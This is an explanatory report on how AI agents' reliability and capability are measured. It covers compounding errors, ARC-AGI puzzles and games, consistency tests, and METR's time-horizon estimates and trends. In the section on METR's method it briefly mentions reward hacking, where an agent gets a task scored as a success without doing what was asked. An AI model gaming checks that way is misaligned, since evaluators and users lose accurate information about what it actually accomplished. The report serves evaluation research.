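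Repairing only some errors seems to have helped very little. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they repaired every error, 18.0% of those in which they repaired some, and 20.6% of those in which they repaired none. This is mostly what one would expect if a single unrepaired error ruins a chain. But agents still completed about a fifth of the tasks in which they repaired nothing, so some errors must have been harmless, and pⁿ underestimates the chance of success in those cases.

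### Errors that lead to more errors

The assumption of a constant error rate is also doubtful. Sinha and colleagues tested it with a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best, the open model Qwen3-32B, had a more than 50% chance of making at least one mistake within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result, far above the rate on the first turn.

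To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. With an error-free history, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100, so length alone did little harm. Their accuracy at that turn fell as the share of errors rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. A plausible cause is that models are trained to predict text, and the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes includes another mistake.

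Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do much more in one turn. Sinha and colleagues asked models to look up the numbers assigned to many words and add them. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not get past six. If the steps were independent, GPT-5's result implies about one lasting error per 10,000 steps. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that models that generate text token by token are bound to fail at long tasks, though looking up and adding numbers is much simpler than most work.

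Later studies of similar effects in newer models, using other tasks, suggest that reasoning is a less complete fix than it had seemed. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check these before solving it themselves. On 13 competition problems, one wrong solution cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 55% to 31%, GPT-5's from 88% to 82% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 94% to 90%. On some other problem sets, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost no accuracy. Telling the open models that the supplied solution was wrong did not remove the effect. *Pigeonholing* (2026) likewise reports that wrong answers in the prompt cause mistakes on problems that models can otherwise solve.

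Both experiments included Qwen3 models, so the difference probably comes from the tasks. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the reasoning models did not refer back to their earlier answers, whereas Cheng and colleagues had models examine the faulty draft. An agent retrying a failed step is closer to the second case, so its later attempts may be worse than its first. The recovery formula would then overestimate success, but retries would still help. With p = 0.95 and c = 0.9, if every retry had only a 50% chance of success, a hundred steps would still succeed 40% of the time.

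Self-conditioning is harder to isolate in agents, because difficult tasks cause both errors and failure. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, a simulated household that an agent explores through text. The agent succeeded in 40.1% of runs with no failed actions, and in 6.7% of runs where failed actions and error messages took up at least 40% of the record. The researchers then paused other runs and inserted failed actions into the history, leaving the household and the number of remaining moves unchanged. Three failures lowered success by 8 to 9 points, but three harmless turns of the same length lowered it by nearly 6. Across all their comparisons, the errors themselves lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 points. So self-conditioning is real here, but its effect is much smaller than the difference between 40.1% and 6.7%. Wang and colleagues tested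 GPT-5.1 and other leading models only by comparing success rates across runs, without inserting failures.

Longer tasks can be harder even before anything has gone wrong. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, on chains of small calculations. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the same steps were the first half of a 48-step task. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A per-step success rate measured on short tasks may therefore be too high for long ones.

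### The half-life model

Steps are awkward to count in real work, since nobody can say how many there are in debugging a program. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, uses time instead. He began with METR's 50% horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. He then proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Its success rate on a task of length *t* is

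S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀),

where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, or half-life. Doubling the length squares the chance of success. An agent with even odds of finishing Monday's work has a one in four chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model also predicts how far the horizon shrinks when an employer demands more reliability. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. If an agent's 50% horizon is 12 hours, its 80% horizon should be nearly 4 hours and its 99% horizon about 10 minutes.

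Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio is about a quarter, which Ord thought close enough to the predicted third, given the noise. Human results departed more clearly from a constant failure rate. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so they should have managed about 6% at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%. They may have been better at repairing mistakes, or the figures may have combined results from people of different ability.

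In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate for agents too. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis that used a more flexible curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k),

where λ sets the overall timescale and *k* sets how the risk changes. The risk of failure per minute is constant if k = 1, falls during a task if *k* is smaller and rises if it is larger. The estimates were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, the 80% horizon is only about 15% of the 50% horizon, less than half of what the half-life model predicts.

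### Tasks that differ in kind

Ord took the low values of *k* to mean that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. But a wide gap between the two horizons can also arise when some tasks are much harder for an agent than others of the same length, a possibility he had raised in a footnote in 2025.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 50% of 12-hour tasks and 80% of 90-minute tasks, so that its 80% horizon is one eighth of its 50% horizon. A constant failure rate can produce almost exactly this ratio if one task in seven is impossible for the agent at any length. The impossible tasks account for 14 of the 20 percentage points of failure that an 80% standard allows. To keep its other failures within the remaining 6 points, the agent has to be nearly perfect on the other tasks, so they must be short. A 50% standard allows 36 points for those failures, so the tasks can be much longer.

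Zhao proves a more general result for the type of curve that METR fits. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the curve is compatible with a risk of failure that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Running more tasks of the same kind once each would not show which of these is true.

Repeated runs of the same task show that much of what looks like a random chance of failure is a difference between tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If an agent had an independent 50% chance of success on each run, six runs of one task would all end the same way about 3% of the time. Zhao cites a similar result across the models METR tested, in which 83% of the sets of runs had the same outcome every time, compared with about 60% expected if runs were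 independent.

Zhao's own analysis of repeated runs found no evidence that the risk of failure falls during a task, and for several leading models it pointed to a rise. But the evidence for a rise disappeared in the newer of METR's two data sets when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on. Inferring a rise also assumes that the start of a long task is as easy as a short task, which was not true in the calculation experiment.

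Retries and better checks help against random slips, but if an agent consistently fails a task, trying again usually won't help. The agent in the example fails one in seven tasks regardless of their length, so it could never reach 90% reliability, even on short tasks. The remedy is to identify the tasks it consistently fails and give them to someone else.

### How reliability must scale with length

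The chance of finishing a long task can be calculated without assuming that errors at different steps are independent. Let *u* be the chance that an agent makes a lasting error, one that is never repaired, at a given step when everything before it has turned out right. If the work counts only when every step ends up right, the chance of finishing is exactly the product of (1 − *u*) over all the steps. For a 90% chance of finishing a hundred steps, *u* must average about one in 950, and for a thousand steps, about one in 9,500. To keep the same chance of finishing work that is ten times longer, an agent must make about a tenth as many lasting errors per step, either by making fewer errors or by repairing more of them.

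The value of *u* depends on the model, the scaffold and how visible mistakes are in the work, so it cannot be derived from the mathematics alone. It cannot be safely inferred from the 50% horizon either. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while Ord's revised curve with k = 0.6 gives less than 40 seconds. METR's curve gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the revised curve does, and Ord notes that the existing data are not enough to tell which of these two curves is right. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

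## Tests of breadth and of learning new tasks

An agent may fail some tasks every time and never fail others of the same length, so its average success rate is a poor guide to how it will do on an untested task. A claim of general intelligence is mostly a claim about untested tasks. High scores in many fields are only weak evidence for it, because a developer can raise scores one field at a time with the right training data. Transfer, or success on tasks unlike those in training, is better evidence. But a system that transfers well can still be so weak in one ordinary ability that it does poorly at any work that depends on it.

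### Puzzles made of coloured squares

The best-known test of transfer is ARC-AGI, a series that began with Chollet's 2019 paper and that the ARC Prize Foundation now runs. Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each grid up to 30 squares by 30, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed outline with yellow, or to slide each shape down until it hits something. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, and solving it requires no knowledge beyond basic notions of objects and geometry. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper introducing the third version.

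On the ARC-AGI puzzles, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to figures from Chollet quoted by Willison (2024). In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit on computing and 87.5% with far more computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles.

The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025 with the same format but harder rules, which often apply in sequence or depend on one another. People take about five minutes per puzzle and get 60% right on average. In May 2025 o3 scored 3%. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, and the top five entries in ARC Prize's *Results* are within two points of each other, so the test no longer separates the best systems.

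That rise probably comes partly from transfer and partly from practice. A developer can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the answers with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that worked, repeating this millions of times. The foundation believes that something like this happened with both versions, whether or not anyone intended it. It cites the behaviour of Google's Gemini 3, which was given grids of plain numbers and used ARC's code for matching numbers to colours, although the prompt did not mention it. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC puzzles, but it does not show how much that exposure raised its score.

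Very small systems also score higher than they should on a test of general intelligence. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a model trained from scratch with 76 million parameters, tiny by the standards of language models, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. The model almost certainly can't draft an email, but its score is more than ten times o3's.

### Games without instructions

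ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles of earlier versions with 135 short games. On each turn the player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours, and can press one of a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy and teaches the basic mechanism, which later levels combine with others. The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable objects so that knowledge from the internet would be of little use. They published only 25 of the games, and most of the mechanisms in the private games do not appear in the public ones.

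The score depends on how many actions the player takes, because a player who understands a game wastes fewer of them. For each level that an AI completes, its score is

S = (h/a)²,

where *a* is the number of actions it took and *h* is the number that a good but not exceptional human player took on a first attempt. A cap limits the credit for beating people. An AI that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Reasoning between moves costs nothing. Later levels carry more weight, so an AI that completed only the first level of a five-level game, as efficiently as a person, would score about 7% for that game.

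The best score at launch was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Models evidently either failed to finish even the first level of most games or finished it very inefficiently. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the next two models, after which scores rose very fast.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard scaffold | Scaffold that keeps the model's reasoning |
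|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The November figures on the standard scaffold come from Faisal; earlier reports had put Claude Fable 5.2 at 79%. ARC Prize's results page shows only the higher figure for the newest models and does not name the scaffold, so comparing GPT-5.6's 7.8% with GPT-6.2's 100% mixes two kinds of test. On the standard scaffold alone, OpenAI's models still went from 7.8% to 70.3% in about four months.

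The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers could keep it if at least two of them finished. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. A model that scores 70% on the harder private games is probably better at them than a typical person, though not better than the best of ten.

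ARC Prize had wrongly expected that AI would need much more exploration than people even after it learned to win. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra took 51.7% fewer actions per level, on average, than the median person who completed the level. In the replays, Astra invented a shorthand for each game and used it to note where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next, which may explain why it needed fewer actions. Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, was pleased to see Astra use one, but wrote that nobody knows how robust the ability is outside such games.

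### Why the scaffold matters so much

GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points higher with a different scaffold, which gave it no extra information about the games. The standard scaffold discards the model's private reasoning after every action. The model can still see its recent moves and any short notes it wrote, but not the reasoning behind them, so in effect it has to work out the game again every turn from its notes. Once the record passes 175,000 characters, the scaffold also drops the oldest part.

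OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did badly at two-dimensional puzzle games. They changed two settings. One kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other turned on compaction, which Codex also uses and which summarises long histories instead of dropping old text. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

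One odd result from ARC Prize fits this explanation. On the standard scaffold, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off but only 17.5% with a little reasoning. This is plausibly because a model without private reasoning works through the problem in its visible reply, which the scaffold keeps. Discarding the reasoning was also more expensive. At the highest reasoning setting, the standard run cost $26,098, compared with $17,332 for the run that kept the reasoning.

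The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the gap as a reason to discount the 99.9%, but its headline gives the scaffold too much credit. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two settings and still reached only 38.3%, on easier games, so most of the rise from there to 99.9% has to come from the newer model. Preserved reasoning also differs from scaffolds built for particular games, because it only stops the model from forgetting and contains no hints about any game. With a game-specific scaffold written by a team at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

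Which score to use depends on the comparison. The standard scaffold gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize argues that a future AGI should manage under those conditions. The other scaffold seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human testers could remember their reasoning from one key press to the next. The standard score is still useful as a measure of how well a model writes notes for a successor that has no other information, which agents on long jobs have to do whenever their context window fills up.

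### What the games leave out

ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games are small and closed. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every game has a definite way to win and ends within minutes. Most work has none of these features. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 and to focus it on the invention of new ideas.

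Scores on the games may also have depended on spatial perception, not only on the ability to learn new tasks. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games that imitate the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, using short strings instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five, although it had scored 0.4% on the real test. The imitations are rough, and the public originals are easier than the private games, but the gap is so wide that poor spatial perception probably explains much of the early models' failure. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that perception was not the obstacle, because the Duke scaffold solved some games through the same interface. However, that scaffold let the model examine the grids with Python code, which can find shapes without spatial perception.

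A high score can also come from specialised engineering. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on an open model, that scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard using a single graphics processor for nine hours. Frieder credits many separate choices in design and training, none of them decisive. This purpose-built system appears to do about as well as GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard scaffold, though the scores are not strictly comparable because the competition uses different games from those used for commercial models. The foundation tries to keep systems prepared for the games off its official leaderboard, but it cannot tell whether a company has trained a general model on thousands of similar games.

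### Holes in simple abilities

Kelly and colleagues tested directly for gaps in AI systems' abilities. They grouped the questions of Humanity's First Exam into 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change names, order or layout but keep the logic.

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 85.8% when all sixteen answers had to be right. This drop could come from random slips or from a few questions that a model always gets wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent model, had almost no random slips. It got 97.8% of questions right on one try and 97.9% when one success in four was enough, so extra tries barely helped. If its errors had been random, it would have given sixteen right answers in a row about 70% of the time. It actually did so 92.4% of the time, because its errors were concentrated in a few questions. Across all 18 models,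 about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

These gaps are surprisingly narrow. When one of the 12 best models failed in a family, it usually failed on only one of the four versions. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while there were very few failures on the other three. The models could therefore reason about space, but something in one picture misled most of them, and nobody could have predicted which picture from their success on the others. Similarly, an employer who sees an agent handle three invoices without mistakes cannot tell from those whether it will get the fourth right.

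Errors of visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. Most of these errors are misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects, and many answers are off by one. The share is approximate because an AI model classified the errors, but classification by a second model from another company gave 72%. More reasoning barely helps on vision questions. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from low to high, its consistent score on vision questions rose from 66.8% to 69.9%, while its score on mathematical and symbolic questions rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest score on ARC-AGI-3's standard scaffold, got only 62.4% on vision questions by the same strict measure.

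People scored 90.8% on single tries, below the five best models, even after Kelly and colleagues had removed every question that more than one in four people missed. Before this filter, people scored 80.3%. Another filter selected questions that some model had failed, which lowered the models' scores, though it mostly relied on older models. People and models differ most in where they make errors. Across 19 kinds of question, people's accuracy and the models' accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the models' weakest areas. People would also fail if generality required having "no holes". The models' holes are a bigger practical problem because employers know roughly where people's holes are and have built their checks around them.

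### One number for many benchmarks

AI models' scores on different tests tend to rise together, as people's do, which suggests a general factor like the general ability at the top of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Fourteen models have scores on both ARC-AGI-2, which uses abstract grid puzzles, and Humanity's First Exam, which includes tasks such as counting coffee mugs. These tasks have little in common, yet the two rankings of the models have a correlation of about 0.9, where 1 would mean an identical order.

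The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, uses this regularity to condense results on many benchmarks into one number per model. It borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *k*. The predicted score of the model on the benchmark is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D))).

A model whose capability *C* equals a benchmark's difficulty *D* should score 50%, and the slope *k* sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes that point. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores together. Because most models have scores on several benchmarks, the method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, and a new, harder benchmark can extend the scale after an old one saturates. MindStudio, a software vendor, reports that GPT-6 Astra had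 the highest index of any model when it came out.

Gregory Lewis objected in August 2026 that no scale of this kind has meaningful units. The zero point and the size of a unit are conventions, because the formula's predictions stay the same if 100 is added to every *C* and *D*, or if every *C* and *D* is doubled and every *k* is halved. The same is true of degrees Celsius, but equal steps in temperature correspond to something physical, while equal steps on the index depend only on the choice of curve. With a slope of 1, a model gains one unit by improving from 50% to 73% on a benchmark, or from 95% to 98%. Another curve could stretch the top of the scale, keeping every model in the same order but making the same history look like an acceleration. The index is therefore sound for ranking models, but claims about whether progress is speeding up need other support, such as a link to the length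 of task that models can finish.

The general factor itself is also open to doubt, because newer models have usually had more computing power and better training than older ones, and companies try to improve all the popular abilities at once. Scores would then rise together even if the abilities were separate, much as height and vocabulary rise together in children. A fairer check compares models of about the same age. Gemini 4 Hydrogen and GPT-6 Astra were released about ten weeks apart. On the consistent measure in Humanity's First Exam, they scored 93.3% and 92.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but 47.9% and 73.9% on vision questions. A single score for each model would hide the difference in vision, which would be the main concern of a company choosing a system to read delivery notes.

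Finally, a common factor can reflect only the abilities that benchmarks test. Most benchmarks come from mathematics, programming, science and other fields where answers are easy to mark. An index built from them would not reflect GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage.

### Memory and continual learning

Continual learning means learning from experience during use and keeping what was learned, without losing older skills. Developers normally freeze a language model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, before they release it. So anything the model learns during use has to stay in its prompt or in files it can reread.

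Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns how well such records work within one task, where the gains have been large. The foundation's report on the previous year's competition, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), listed memory among the new abilities that ARC-AGI-3 would require, and the results support this. Preserved reasoning and summaries nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Frieder's agents tested ideas about a game in short bursts of moves, then saved the rules they had confirmed, the ideas they had ruled out and some reusable scripts in files, which remained available when the context window filled up. In another set-up, ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program for finding its way, added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. The winning paper in the 2026 competition, by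 Alexis Fox and co-authors, uses a simpler method that keeps the complete history of a game and lets the model search it with code.

In all these cases the model itself stays the same, but some earlier entrants did change it. The best systems of the 2024 competition used test-time training, in which a system briefly retrains on a puzzle's examples before answering, and reached 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1. That is learning in the fuller sense, but each puzzle has its own rule, so what the system learned from one was of little use for the next.

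People who completed an ARC-AGI-3 game typically took about eight minutes. Notes that work for a game that short may not work for a job that builds on months of context, where the agent has to decide what to write down long before it is clear what will matter.

ARC-AGI-3 cannot test whether learning lasts from one job to the next, because its designers tested each game against the others to make sure it was different. They wanted players to meet something new every time. If the code that Astra wrote for its maze helped it with a similar maze a week later, that would be good evidence of lasting learning. A test of continual learning would need a long series of related jobs, in which a system that remembered the early ones would do better at the later ones.

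## How long a task agents can finish: the time-horizon measurements

Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3's short games is a poor guide to whether an agent can finish work that takes a day. METR tests agents on tasks that take a skilled person from less than a minute to about 30 hours. Its headline result for each model is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the agent should succeed half the time. Forecasters rely heavily on this figure. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

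Time horizons measure the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, so a horizon of 12 hours does not mean that an agent can work unattended for 12 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and need to look up less.

### From timed tasks to a curve

The suite that METR used from January 2026 has 228 tasks, such as writing a function to a specification or training a program to sort data into classes. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. The tasks fall into 79 families of similar problems.

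METR first measures how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to work as fast as they can with generally the same instructions and tools as the agents. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that about four people typically attempt each task, and that the task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. For the 29% of tasks with no valid human time, often because too few people succeeded, METR used an expert's estimate.

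METR then uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold for each model, and runs the agent six times on every task in the main set, with limits on time and the amount of text. Software and staff check the runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a task scored as a success without doing what was asked. Several reviewers check the suspicious runs and correct the scores.

The last stage fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures:

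ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, α is higher for more capable agents, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from eight to sixteen. Large families of tasks get less weight per task, so that twenty versions of one puzzle do not dominate the result. The 50% horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half, and the 80% horizon is the value at which *p* is 0.8.

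Time-horizon measurements depend on the time a task takes humans being a good predictor of how difficult it is for agents. If it were not, the curve would be nearly flat and the point where it crossed 50% would mean very little. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that human time strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this for the larger suite, except for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes.

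### From 50% to 95% on the same curve

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours. Its odds of success are 1 to 1 at 12 hours and 4 to 1 at 1.5 hours. Halving 12 hours three times gives 1.5 hours, so each halving multiplies the odds by the cube root of 4, or about 1.59. A 95% success rate means odds of 19 to 1, which takes about 6.4 halvings, so the 95% horizon is just under 9 minutes.

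The 9-minute figure comes mostly from the choice of curve, so it doesn't show that an employer can safely give the agent only very small jobs. The half-life model, which assumes a constant risk of failure per minute of human time, would give the same agent a 95% horizon of 53 minutes if it were fitted to the 12-hour figure alone, without the 80% one.

METR does not publish horizons at very high success rates, partly because faulty tasks would distort them. If the scoring program were broken on one short task in twenty, even a perfect agent could not score above 95% on short tasks. The curve also has only two adjustable numbers, so one slope has to fit both easy and hard tasks. In a January 2026 note on the method's limitations, METR points out that, as a result, an agent that gets better at tasks it rarely solves can end up with a lower 80% horizon. Extra successes on long tasks flatten the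 curve, so it reaches 80% at a shorter task length. A more flexible curve would avoid this, but METR had not adopted one because the 80% figure began as a check on the 50% figure and because it wanted a method that readers could follow.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace, since the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve.

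### The record up to the spring of 2026

METR first estimated the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model of early 2025, at about 50 minutes. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, with an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and remeasured 14 models. The table gives both sets of estimates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. It also includes two models that METR measured only on the larger suite.

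| Model | First suite | Larger suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 min (2.5–10) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) |
| o3 | 1.6 h (0.8–2.8) | 2.0 h (1.2–3.4) |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 h (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 h (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 h (1.8–21) | 5.3 h (2.8–12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | about 12 h (5.3–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | at least 16 h |

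GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55% although the model had not changed, mainly because the tasks had changed and because results vary by chance from one set of runs to another. METR also ran the first suite's tasks on two different testing systems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes on one and 164 on the other. Neither difference is surprising, given how wide the intervals are. A gap of 20% or 30% between two models is therefore no evidence that one is better.

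The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is much less precise than the earlier ones. Its interval extends to 66 hours, more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, warns in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* against taking the 12-hour estimate literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the human completion times for them are more often guesses. Cotra also reports that, of 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. That left only five it never solved, so the suite could hardly show the limit of its ability.

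METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon measurements in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. The model's result of "at least 16 hours" therefore reflects the limits of the test as much as the model's ability.

As a suite saturates, small decisions in the analysis also affect the estimates more. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps the fitted numbers from becoming extreme. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older ones. The January estimates in the table predate the correction.

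### Seven months, then about four

METR measures the speed of progress by plotting the logarithm of the time horizon against release date for the best models of their time, then fitting a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. In March 2025, METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which means it slightly more than tripled each year.

The method doesn't force the points onto such a line, since, as Nguyen and Fithian note, it doesn't use release dates to calculate the horizons. METR also tried a linear trend and a hyperbolic one, which would reach infinity at a finite date, and found that steady doubling fitted much better than either. It rejects an S-shaped trend because it has seen no slowdown from which to work out where the trend would level off.

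Time horizons have doubled faster since 2023. METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days with its first task suite and 131 days with the larger one, which is equivalent to nearly sevenfold growth a year. For the trend since 2024, the estimates are 109 and 89 days respectively. Both calculations used mostly the same models, but the larger suite gave lower horizons for old models such as GPT-4 and higher ones for recent models such as GPT-5, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, and it considers the larger suite better. The estimated doubling time still depends too much on the choice of tasks to be quoted to the nearest week.

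Some of the growth since 2023 may also have been unusually easy to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data of 26 models with a curve that could bend, and found that models have almost as much trouble with tasks that take people 2 minutes as with those that take 30 minutes. A model that can do the first kind can soon do the second. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold rises and look equal on METR's chart. The best models crossed this easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it cannot explain the later rise from one hour to twelve. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential.

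*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 reanalysis, reports that four reasonable growth curves fit the larger suite's results about equally well but give very different forecasts. The doubling time is therefore a good summary of past growth, but anyone who extends it has to assume which curve is right. The reanalysis also estimates that METR's 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten, a much bigger error than any it finds in the main trend.

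### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, after six months without adding points to its chart, METR published results from a new suite, TH2. The suite has tasks that should take people far longer than any in the old one, as well as more open-ended work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence on public models' abilities relevant to AI research.

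*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main figures, taken from the news site The Information. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold each year.

The two suites agree fairly well. If a working week is 40 hours, the best horizon rose from about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February to about 40 hours with Astra in September, which is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months. A doubling time of 3.6 months is not clearly an acceleration, because it is about 110 days and METR's earlier interval for the period since 2023 was 107 to 161 days. News reports on the update gave the original chart's doubling time as four months, but that was the later estimate, and the first was seven months.

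Task lengths of around a working week are less certain than lengths of around an hour. Only 5 of the 31 tasks over eight hours in the previous suite had times measured on people, and most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Measuring these times is difficult because timing four professionals on a week-long task takes a month of skilled work, and some of them will fail. But if an expert estimates 40 hours for a job that would take 20, an agent that completes it gets credit for a task twice as long as the one it did. Nguyen and Fithian, writing a month before the update, also warned that long tasks may not follow the pattern of shorter ones. There could be another flat stretch at 50 or 100 hours, and a straight-line fit would miss it.

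### Tasks that need judgement

METR's older tasks were all verifiable, which is the kind of work developers can most easily train models to do. The new tests include some tasks that only people can grade, chosen because they resemble parts of AI research.

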